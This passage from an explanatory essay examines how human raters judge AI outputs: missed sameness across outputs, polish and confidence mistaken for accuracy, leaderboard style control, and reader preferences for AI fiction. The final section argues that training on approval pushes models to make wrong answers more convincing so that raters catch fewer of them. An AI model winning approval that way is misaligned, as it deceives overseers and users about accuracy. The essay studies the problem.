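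The raters' disagreements can still help reveal the problem. If one rater flags an answer, a second rater flags it too 85% of the time before training and 58% of the time after it. If training had only made shallow answers less frequent, without changing their style, the figure would have stayed at 85%. So a developer who sees the failure rate and the raters' agreement about flagged answers fall together has a reason to look more closely. But if the raters all miss exactly the same answers, they never disagree, and the Dawid-Skene model would estimate their error rate at zero and the share of shallow answers at 15%.

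### Faults that no single output shows

Even perfect raters would miss some faults if they judged one output at a time. These set-level failures, such as sameness, show only across many outputs. Suppose one joke beats a rival model's jokes in 60% of comparisons. A model that produces this joke every time would win 60% of the votes, and so would a model that produces a thousand different jokes of the same quality, so the raters' votes can't be used to distinguish the two.

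Averaging the scores doesn't help, because an average can't be higher than the highest score in it. When each output gets its own score, a model that gives varied answers to a question can't outscore a model that gives only the best-rated of those answers, and it scores lower if any of its answers rate below that one.

A fault like this can therefore grow while the usual measure stays flat. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites another researcher's report of a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

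To detect sameness, someone has to compare outputs with one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended questions from people's conversations with a chatbot, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

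Jiang and colleagues also collected 18,750 human ratings of single answers and 12,500 choices between pairs, with 25 people judging each item. These judgements show which answers people like and where they disagree, but they couldn't reveal that 25 models were giving much the same answers, because nobody saw more than two answers at once.

The amount of sameness the study found is disputed. The study uses the similarity of answers to unrelated questions as its reference point, and Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will be more alike than that. They compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs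 in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some sameness, but less than the first comparison suggested.

The metaphors are easier to interpret than the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues asked the models for a metaphor about time and described two main clusters of answers, one around a river and one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original study's responses, from 43 models, 90% used a river and about 3% used weaving. In a new sample of 750 responses from 15 other models, 80% used a river. A rater who sees one of these metaphors may reasonably think it is good, and cannot know how many other people have just read the same comparison.

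People might choose the river nearly as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and neither study has a human sample to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect one from crowd workers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

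## Do raters mistake polish for substance?

The invented raters in the previous section caught 90% of the plain shallow answers and 40% of the polished ones. To test whether real raters behave like this, researchers need questions with known answers, or versions of the same content that differ only in style. Showing that raters prefer polished text isn't enough, because polished text may also be better. Few studies meet either requirement perfectly, but several come close, and the idea is older than language models.

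### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly wanted to know whether students' evaluations of their teachers meant anything. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, they hypothesised that a sufficiently impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even if its content was meaningless. They hired an actor to play Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. The magazine Significance reports that the psychiatrists and psychologists who heard him asked many questions, liked his replies and suspected nothing.

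The lecture had three audiences, of 11, 11 and 33 people, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*. According to Walker, over 90% of listeners said it had stimulated their thinking. Nobody asked whether they had understood it, though, and this is a weak test because even a confused talk can stimulate thought. The experiment also had no meaningful lecture on the same subject for comparison, so it couldn't show how much of the approval was due to the delivery.

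A later experiment, described in Discover, varied the delivery and the amount of content separately. After watching a lecture, 207 students rated it and took a 26-item test. When the delivery was dull, they gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more material. When it was lively, their ratings did not reflect how much the lecture covered. But the students who saw the lively lectures did better on the test.

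### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran an early controlled test on language model output. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and gave them hidden instructions about style. One instruction asked for cautious, uncertain answers and another for authoritative, persuasive ones. Two more asked for simple words and for complex language with technical terms, respectively. The models also wrote some answers with no style instruction, as a baseline.

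This produced 1,500 outputs. One group of crowd workers scored each output's overall quality, a second marked whether it contained particular kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. Because a change of style might also change the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

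| Style instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every error the crowd workers marked was real, these figures imply that they caught only about 57% of the faulty cautious outputs and 9% of the faulty assertive ones. The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive outputs as in the cautious ones, but a developer who relied on the crowd workers would think that switching from cautious to assertive answers had cut errors by more than two thirds. Complexity made little difference, with the crowd workers catching at most 20% of the faulty simple outputs and 24% of the faulty complex ones.

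The researchers' own figures are imprecise because 300 outputs across five styles is only about 60 per style, so the apparent doubling of errors between cautious and assertive answers could be chance. The crowd workers' shortfall on assertive answers is too large to explain that way. The researchers also acknowledge that their own judgements aren't strictly unbiased, and they noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The experiment therefore changed some of the content along with the tone, which is why it needed a second set of judgements.

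Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the missed errors. Noticing repetition takes no special knowledge, yet the crowd workers reported it in 1.2% of the assertive outputs and 3.2% of the complex ones, while the researchers found it in 10.5% and 15.2%. The two groups were much closer when there was no style instruction, with the crowd workers reporting repetition in 3.2% of outputs and the researchers in 5.1%.

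### Why marking errors separately didn't help

The crowd workers who looked for errors answered a separate yes-or-no question about each type of error. They were instructed to judge each type independently and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Still, Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an opinion of the whole answer first, and that this opinion affects their answers to the detailed questions.

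Part of their evidence comes from an attention check. In an earlier round of the study, the researchers sometimes showed raters an output that a model had written for a different request. The raters correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request. They seem to have become more likely to find other faults in an answer once they had decided it was bad.

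Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Elangovan and colleagues argue that fluent text can produce it in the other direction, by making an answer seem more truthful. The problem also appeared in machine translation. Saphra and colleagues describe how evaluators' scores on separate criteria remained correlated, which suggests that people had trouble judging the criteria separately. (Some correlation is to be expected even from perfect evaluators, if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.)

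Checking facts also takes more work than spotting other faults. Hosking and colleagues found that agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for whether an answer refused the request but only 0.64 for factual errors. A refusal is obvious from reading the answer, but a wrong date in a confident paragraph looks like a right one. The raters earned £0.60 for checking a pair of outputs for every type of error, so they had little reason to spend ten minutes on one date.

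When another group gave the same outputs a single overall score, refusals lowered the score most and factual errors had much less effect. Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't show which causes the other, because raters may judge an answer more assertive because they already think it is good.

Elangovan and colleagues suggest splitting an answer into individual facts. Hosking's raters instead looked for one type of error at a time, but they still read the whole answer, including its confident tone.

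### Models that copied only the style

Hosking and colleagues asked their models for a confident tone. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) describe models that picked one up as a by-product of training. The researchers trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to transfer some of its ability cheaply. They then showed crowd workers unlabelled pairs of answers to 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model. The workers judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers equal to ChatGPT's or better.

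The 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 after this training. ChatGPT scored 31. More training on ChatGPT's general answers did not improve the model's scores on tests of coding or broad academic knowledge either.

The style did change. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model used one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of the original model's answers to have an authoritative tone, and 98% of the imitation model's. On both measures, the imitation model matched ChatGPT about as closely as a second answer from ChatGPT would. In one published example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain a machine-learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct, but the imitation model's is completely wrong.

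The crowd workers had reason to see some merit in the imitation models, which stayed on task when the original models often ignored the request. Users care about that. The 70% also includes ties. More importantly, the raters and the factual test used different questions, so the study doesn't show how many wrong answers the raters approved. It does show that a developer can't infer a model's factual knowledge from ratings like these. The ratings made it look as though the imitation had nearly caught up with ChatGPT, when on Natural Questions it had fallen further behind.

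A result on programming questions that Hosking and colleagues cite has a similar gap. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Since the other 48% had no errors, all the preferred answers could in principle have been correct. We'd need to know how often people preferred the faulty answers.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

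In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants questions with known answers, along with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate how likely the model's answer was to be right. In one experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third version gave no reasons, only the answer and a few words about how sure the model was.

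Each participant saw a question once, but different participants saw the same question and answer with different explanations. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was long than when it was short, and least confident when the answer came without reasons.

The extra confidence would be justified if the longer explanations had helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The analysis favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about four to one. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability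 that people didn't get from the explanations.

A longer explanation contains more reasons as well as more words, so this design doesn't hold all the content fixed. But people who could evaluate the extra reasons should have become better at spotting wrong answers, and these participants didn't. Most lacked the knowledge to evaluate them. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

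The researchers also chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, including many that the models were likely to get wrong, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People used to a chatbot that is usually right might have overestimated the models' accuracy more here than they would on everyday questions. That could have inflated their overconfidence, but it doesn't explain why longer explanations increased it.

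Asking raters how sure they are may not reveal their mistakes either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims using explanations from a model, retrieved evidence or both. Even when they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People without this help were less confident. So a developer who kept only the confident ratings would keep many of the mistakes.

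### Medical advice from a model

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how people rate medical answers, where mistakes can do harm. They collected 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high and low accuracy. In the second of three experiments, 96 members of the public rated a mixture of doctors' answers, high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and low-accuracy GPT-3 answers without knowing who or what had written them.

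| Answers | Rated valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' for validity and trust, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Length can't explain the result, because the low-accuracy answers were shorter, averaging 40 words to the doctors' 47. Participants did find GPT-3's answers significantly easier to understand. One of the doctors' replies, about taping fingers for American football, contains several typos and an unclosed bracket.

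*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* appeared in NEJM AI in 2025, but the "low accuracy" in its title covers a wide range. Physicians answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each answer was accurate, and three maybes and a yes were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group. Some answers in that group may have been merely incomplete.

The physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to judge GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without telling them the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original physicians, who knew the source, rated GPT-3's answers much lower. The expert reference may therefore have been biased against the model. If so, some of the "low accuracy" answers were better than their label, and the public was less mistaken than the headline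 result suggests.

The comparison between GPT-3's two groups of answers is more useful because the same model wrote both. The public rated its trust in the answers that physicians considered accurate at 4.26, and its trust in the others at 4.06. Lay ratings this close would be a weak filter for bad medical advice, though we can't tell from the study exactly how bad the advice was.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

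Length also affects general ratings. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose as answers got longer, until the answers became repetitive. A public leaderboard has no known right answers to help separate the value of the extra text from voters' liking for long text, but its many votes can be used to estimate how votes vary with style.

Arena's version of this is called style control. It adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula, which otherwise uses only the two models' scores. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes:

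P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γz))

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ measures how strongly votes follow length. One way to calculate z is to divide the difference between the two lengths by their sum. Headings, lists and bold text can each have their own z and γ. A form of logistic regression estimates these γ values together with the model scores.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes when their answers are equally long, and in 75% when A's answer is three times as long. With equal lengths, z is 0 and the odds are 1.5 to 1, so a − b is ln 1.5, or 0.41. With the longer answers, z is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5 and the odds are 3 to 1, so a − b + γz is ln 3, or 1.10. Length accounts for the remaining 0.69, so γ is 0.69/0.5, or about 1.4. If A usually writes the longer answers, a leaderboard based on raw votes would put it up to 1.10 ahead, but style control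 would put it 0.41 ahead.

The calculation depends on A's answers varying in length. If they were always three times as long as B's, the votes between these two models couldn't show whether the 1.10 came from the model or the length. The software would have to estimate γ from votes on other models, which assumes that voters treat length the same way in every comparison.

Even with plenty of variation, γ only measures the association between votes and length. A's answer might be longer because it includes an exception that B's omits, and voters might choose it for that reason. The regression would still attribute those votes to length, and the adjustment would remove credit that A should keep. In the worked example, if all the long answers won because of extra substance, A's 1.10 on those questions would be justified, yet style control would cut its lead by more than half. The same applies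 to a numbered list that makes instructions easier to follow.

Style control can also correct too little, because it only adjusts for features that someone has thought to count. Headings are easy to count but a confident tone isn't, and Hosking's results suggest that tone matters a great deal. If a model wins votes by sounding confident, those votes will still raise its adjusted score unless tone varies with length or formatting.

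An experiment could separate presentation from content more cleanly by having people choose between an answer and a padded or reformatted version of it, with somebody checking that the facts and reasons are identical. Any consistent preference would then come from the presentation. The result would probably differ between, say, recipes and legal questions, so a site would need to repeat the experiment for different kinds of request and as models change.

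### When polish took effort

It can be reasonable to trust polished text. Before language models, a clear, well-organised report usually took time to write, and a writer willing to spend that time may also have been more likely to check the facts. Even a reader who knew nothing about the subject could therefore treat polish as evidence of care.

Suppose half of all reports come from careful authors and half from careless ones. Because polishing takes work, careful authors polish 80% of their reports and careless authors only 20%. Out of 100 reports, 40 are careful and polished and 10 are careless and polished, so a polished report has an 80% chance of being careful. If a writing tool then makes polishing easy and careless authors polish 80% of their reports too, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for a report picked at random. A reader who still relies on polish will trust too many careless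 reports. They will also be unfair to careful authors who don't use the tool, because an unpolished report is now as likely to be careful as a polished one.

Training Gudibande's imitation models on ChatGPT's answers gave nearly all of their output an authoritative tone, while their score on factual questions fell. Because the tone appeared whether or not an answer was correct, raters could no longer use it to decide which answers to believe.

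Tone can become useful again if it is tied to reliability. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants explanations that began by saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of how confident it really was. People believed these statements and judged answers less likely to be right when the model sounded unsure. The researchers then simulated an honest model by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than participants who had read the models' usual explanations.

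People relied on tone in the same way in both analyses, and this helped when the tone carried information. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because knowing that a model is unsure doesn't tell you the right answer.

### Layout that helps the reader

A developer might reply that raters should reward polish, since a clear answer is more useful than a muddled one. The experiment with 207 students supports this, because a lively delivery improved their test scores as well as their opinion of the lecture. The HealthTap participants' complaint about the doctors' replies was also reasonable, since accurate advice does little good if the patient can't follow it.

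But people don't reliably prefer the presentation that works best. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu to a single-level one, even though they were much faster and made fewer errors with the single-level one. They also cite research showing that appearance influences people most at first, or in one-off tests, and matters less as they keep using a product. Most raters see an answer once and never have to act on it. A developer could test whether a layout helps by giving people the same content in two layouts and measuring how well they understand it or carry out the instructions.

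A layout that passes this test deserves credit for clarity, but not for accuracy. Headings and short steps make both right and wrong answers easier to understand and remember, so a clearly written mistake may do more damage than one that readers can't follow.

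## Is a reader who prefers the machine's prose mistaken?

If a chatbot gives the wrong date, someone can look up the right one and show that a rater who approved the answer made a mistake. But when a reader enjoys a machine's story more than a published author's, the reader usually hasn't missed a fact, and it isn't obvious what would count as a mistake. A developer who uses story ratings to train or rank models still has to decide whose preference to use as the reference.

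### Six short stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published an experiment on this question in the journal Judgment and Decision Making in 2026. According to Infobae's *Textos de IA o escritos por humanos* (2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader, not always truthfully, that the author was a person or an AI, and asked how absorbing and how good the story was.

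ChatGPT's stories got higher ratings on both counts. Readers also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, and The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's stories falsely labelled as human.

In La Nación's *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas por una IA*, Weisberg attributes the preference to ChatGPT's stories being easier to understand, because they stated their themes directly while human writers tend to be subtler. This is the processing fluency described earlier, and ease of reading may be a real merit in a story. But some of the quality questions covered more than enjoyment, such as whether the style was advanced and whether the characters had depth. Readers can hardly be wrong about whether they enjoyed a story, but they could be wrong about the characters' depth,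 for example if they mistake a narrator's explanation of a character's feelings for complexity.

The large number of readers makes it unlikely that these three ChatGPT stories did better by luck, but it is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's stories in general. If ChatGPT's stories and published ones were equally likely to win a pairing, ChatGPT would still win all three one time in eight. One of the published stories might also be unusually hard to read, and adding more readers instead of more stories wouldn't show that. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) used even fewer stories. He gave 20 people two by ChatGPT and one by Alberto Moravia, without saying who wrote them, and found only modest differences.

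Sears and Weisberg also ran two follow-ups in which readers saw a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which was which. The Russian report *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) gives an accuracy of 39.93% among 424 readers in one and 51.97% among 481 in the other. A group of 424 guessing at random would nearly always score between 45% and 55%, so the first group had apparently noticed a difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. They may have liked the machine's story more and assumed that a person had written the better one. The other follow-up didn't repeat this result, so the first result may have come from the particular stories.

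### What the author label changes

When researchers change only the label on a text, any change in the ratings must come from something other than the words. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reported that people rated stories poorly if they were told an AI had written them, whoever the real author was. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) likewise reports that people found identical texts less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped. The researchers tried to reduce this bias in their experiments, but it persisted.

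It's less clear whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. Zhang and Gosline argued for the second explanation in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), a study of persuasive writing. The Villanova experiment can't settle the question for fiction because every reader got one label or the other, which left no unlabelled group as a baseline.

Someone comparing two models' prose should hide who wrote each text, as Arena does, but readers who care about authorship aren't necessarily irrational. Weisberg suggests that they are looking for authenticity. Readers who choose a memoir about grief partly to learn how someone lived through it have good reason to care whether that person exists.

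People may also care less than they say about whether a human wrote what they read. Abel and Johnson had ChatGPT write a story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and told only some readers that it was AI-generated. After the first half, readers rated the story and said how much of their pay they would give up, or how much time they would spend on a dull transcription task, to read the ending. People said they preferred a human-written story, but BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?* reports that most were willing to spend the same money and time whatever the label. Their willingness may partly reflect curiosity about the plot, which readers can feel even if they have a low opinion of the prose.

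### Trained readers changed sides

General readers may lack practice, in which case trained readers would be a better reference. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the two groups in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. They gave three language models from 2024 the same task, with instructions and examples. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of these authors and had it write again.

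The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated general readers, judged pairs of passages, one human and one machine, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference, above 1 means a preference for the machine's passage, and below 1 means a preference for the human's.

| Readers | Quality, prompted models | Quality, fine-tuned model | Match to author's style, prompted models | Match to author's style, fine-tuned model |
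|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.13 | 1.87 | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 | 1.06 | 16.65 |

After fine-tuning, general readers chose the machine's passage for quality about 70% of the time, which is about 2.3 times as often as they chose the human passage. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds were 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, for the machine's passage and 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, for the human one. Dividing 2.33 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 5.4, which is a ratio of odds and not of how often readers chose each passage.

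The trained writers' 1.87 corresponds to choosing the machine's writing 58% of the time. The confidence interval is 1.16 to 3.02, or roughly 52% to 63%. The writers moved from a strong preference for human writing to a slight preference for the machine's. On style, they preferred the machine's writing much more strongly, choosing it 74% of the time.

The fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, with both groups of readers combined, so the result isn't confined to a few passages, as it might be in the Villanova study. But the contest suits the models, because they had trained on everything the author published and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice in a short passage. Winning it doesn't show that a model could write a better novel or develop an original voice.

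Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for the cause with an AI-text detector, which flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were less likely to choose prompted passages that the detector rated as more machine-made, but general readers showed no such dislike. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for about 16% of the trained writers' reaction before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards.

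So the trained writers had been penalising something that general readers didn't mind, and fine-tuning removed much of it. Perhaps the prose really improved, in which case the trained writers were right both times. Or perhaps they had used clichés as a convenient sign of weak writing, and the fine-tuned passages had other weaknesses that were harder to notice. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because its only measure of quality is the judgement of these two groups.

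Trained judgement, used as a reference, will therefore not always favour human prose over a machine's. Anyone who trusted these writers when they rejected the prompted models should also give their later verdict some weight. Dismissing that verdict because a machine wrote the winning passage would make authorship the standard instead of trained judgement.

### If readers' liking is the standard

The simplest answer is that a story succeeds if people like it, so a reader who prefers the machine's prose is not mistaken. Dorothea Lasky, a poet whose work lost to AI-generated poems in another experiment, takes this view in Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, where she welcomes the readers' enjoyment and adds, "I don't care who wrote it."

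This is hard to refute when a reader wants an enjoyable half hour. It is less helpful to a developer, who needs one standard for many readers. General readers in Chakrabarty's study hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted models' passages. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers.

The average of such votes can still reliably favour the machine. Suppose every reader has a 57% chance of choosing the machine's passage, whichever pair they see. Two readers will agree on 51% of pairs (0.57² + 0.43²), exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. With enough votes, the machine's lead will still be unmistakable. Readers can therefore share a small preference, which may be a bias, even when they agree no more often than chance.

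Which text readers prefer also depends on when and how someone asks. They may favour one on first impression, another when the texts are labelled as human or AI, and another when deciding what to buy. Holloway, in *News Summary*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. AI users may also put less effort into covers and marketing, so this doesn't show that buyers disliked the prose, but it is a reason not to assume that blind ratings predict what people buy.

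A reader can be mistaken by their own standard. Someone who loves a story but finds it empty when they reread it a week later may decide that their first judgement was wrong. If people often change their minds about machine stories in this way, a developer who records only first impressions is collecting judgements that the readers themselves would later reject.

### If trained judgement is the standard

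The case for trained judgement is that practice helps people see more in a text. In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), both groups explained their choices. General readers mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that one passage was "easier to follow". Trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage's meaning. The trained writers also gave more detailed explanations and agreed with one another more.

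Agreement could also come from shared schooling, since readers taught the same advice may agree closely and still make the same mistake. Nearly all of these writers had attended or were attending American writing programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite a literary historian who argues that the programmes' advice has changed with the culture, from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s.

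After the study, 21 of the writers discussed learning that a machine had written passages they preferred. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing, and some began to question the criteria they had used. Some came to think the purpose of writing lies more in its process and intention than in its beauty. They may have discovered a real gap in their criteria. But they changed their minds after learning who the author was, so this could also be the label effect again, in experts. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the writers for revised criteria and testing them on new, unlabelled passages.

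### How much can readers put into words?

Giving better reasons would make trained readers a safer reference if people's reasons captured most of what they value. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 2.8 million texts with 317 million human judgements from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism, humour and fiction. For fiction, the judgements included readers' upvotes, magazine selections, awards and book deals.

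They compared three ways of predicting which texts people favoured:

- simple programs that check features such as length;
- programs plus criteria stated in words, such as whether a story "uses verbal economy", with a language model applying the criteria;
- a model trained directly on the texts and people's judgements of them, as well as the criteria.

If the last method predicts better than the second, people share some preference that the stated criteria don't cover. In case criteria were missing, Spangher and colleagues kept searching for new ones and used how often they found one to estimate the value of those still undiscovered. If new criteria keep appearing, many probably remain to be found.

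Stated criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in the group of fields that includes creative writing. They also tended to capture less when more people took part in the judgement, so a rubric would be a poorer substitute for a large readership's judgement than for one editor's.

A reader who says "I just liked it better" may therefore be responding to something real that is hard to describe. But the gap doesn't show that the reader is right, because a model trained on people's votes can learn their shared biases along with their good taste. If raters favour familiar phrasing and no criterion covers it, that bias will look like a preference they can't put into words. Spangher and colleagues removed features they judged irrelevant to quality, but that relied on their own judgement and, in one step, on a language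 model's help. They don't claim that everything left over is tacit knowledge.

Their experiments also suggest a drawback to relying on explicit criteria. The more weight a preference model gave to stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference it lost, but learning the unstated preference did not cause a similar loss of the stated criteria. A developer who replaced readers' choices with an expert-written rubric could make the ratings more consistent and still miss part of what readers and experts both value.

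### If the harm lies in sameness

It's also possible that readers are right about each story and the harm appears only when they read many. Ratings of single outputs can't reveal this, as the earlier section on set-level failures explained. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* makes both points in its title. Some of the writers in that 2024 study could use AI-generated ideas, and ordinary readers then rated the stories one at a time.

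A larger study of more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, described in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, found that they tended to over-explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while human stories had more moral ambiguity and more complicated timelines. The headline calls this bad fiction, but Weisberg thinks readers liked ChatGPT's stories for much the same directness. Readers may enjoy a tidy plot in one story but tire of it after reading many like it.

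Suppose a reader would give a machine's story 7 out of 10 and a human's 6. The machine's stories resemble one another, so the reader gives each one 0.2 points less than the one before, while the human stories are varied and stay at 6. A test with one story from each would show that the reader prefers the machine's. By the sixth story the machine's score has dropped to 6, and over eleven stories the two totals are equal. Over more than eleven, the reader would have been better off with the human stories, even though the first rating was sincere.

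The size of the loss is invented, and it might be zero, since many people happily read detective novels with similar plots for years. But sameness can matter even if no reader gets bored, for instance if new writers find fewer unusual stories to learn from. Readers' enjoyment wouldn't measure that loss, so researchers would have to study what those writers went on to produce.

### Rereading, recall and repetition

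Researchers could test whether first impressions last by giving people a human story and a machine story without labels, recording which they prefer, and asking them again after they reread both some weeks later. If most of those who chose the machine story still preferred it, ease of reading alone would be unlikely to explain their choice. If many switched to the human story, their later judgement would be evidence against their first. Using several dozen stories of each kind would avoid the Villanova study's problem of too few stories.

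The same experiment could test whether trained readers' judgement should carry more weight. Trained readers would choose between the stories once, and researchers would check whether those choices were a better predictor of general readers' opinions after rereading than the general readers' own first choices. If so, trained readers would be noticing on a first reading what others notice only when they reread. If not, their taste might be different but no more accurate, at least as a guide to what other people come to enjoy.

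Recall is harder to interpret, because people might remember a machine's plot better when it is simpler and still forget everything that made it different from another machine's plot. Researchers could ask readers, a month after reading, to describe a scene or image they still think about, and see whether strangers can match the description to the right story among several on the same theme. Forgetting a story would count against a claim that it was distinctive, but it wouldn't prove that the reader was wrong to enjoy it.

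Researchers could measure the effect of repetition by randomly assigning people to read nine machine stories, nine varied human stories or a mixture, and then having everyone rate the same unlabelled machine story. If the people who had read nine machine stories rated it lower than the other groups did, the earlier stories must have changed its appeal. A second test with a human story at the end would show whether those readers had tired of machine prose in particular or just of reading. They might instead rate the machine story higher, since repeated exposure can make a style more likeable. A higher rating would not show whether they had learned to appreciate the style or had merely got used to it.

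## Does training on human approval make outputs harder to judge?

In the invented example of a false improvement, training made shallow answers more polished, and raters then missed more of them. There is a simple reason to expect real training to do something similar, even if the model has no intention to mislead. Training keeps changes that raise the model's score. If the score comes from human approval, anything that wins approval will raise it, including mistakes that raters can't see.

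Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of wrong answers with a convincing argument, and 30% of wrong answers with a weak one. Correcting a weakly argued wrong answer raises its chance of approval by 60 percentage points, and making its argument convincing raises it by 30. But the model may lack the knowledge or information it needs to correct the answer. It can then raise the chance of approval only by making the argument convincing, and raters who used to catch 70% of these wrong answers end up catching 40%.

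So we should expect outputs to become harder to judge mainly where correct answers are hard for the model to produce, or where the reward depends little on correctness. The best-known experiment on this question was an extreme case of both.

### Pushing a reward model too far

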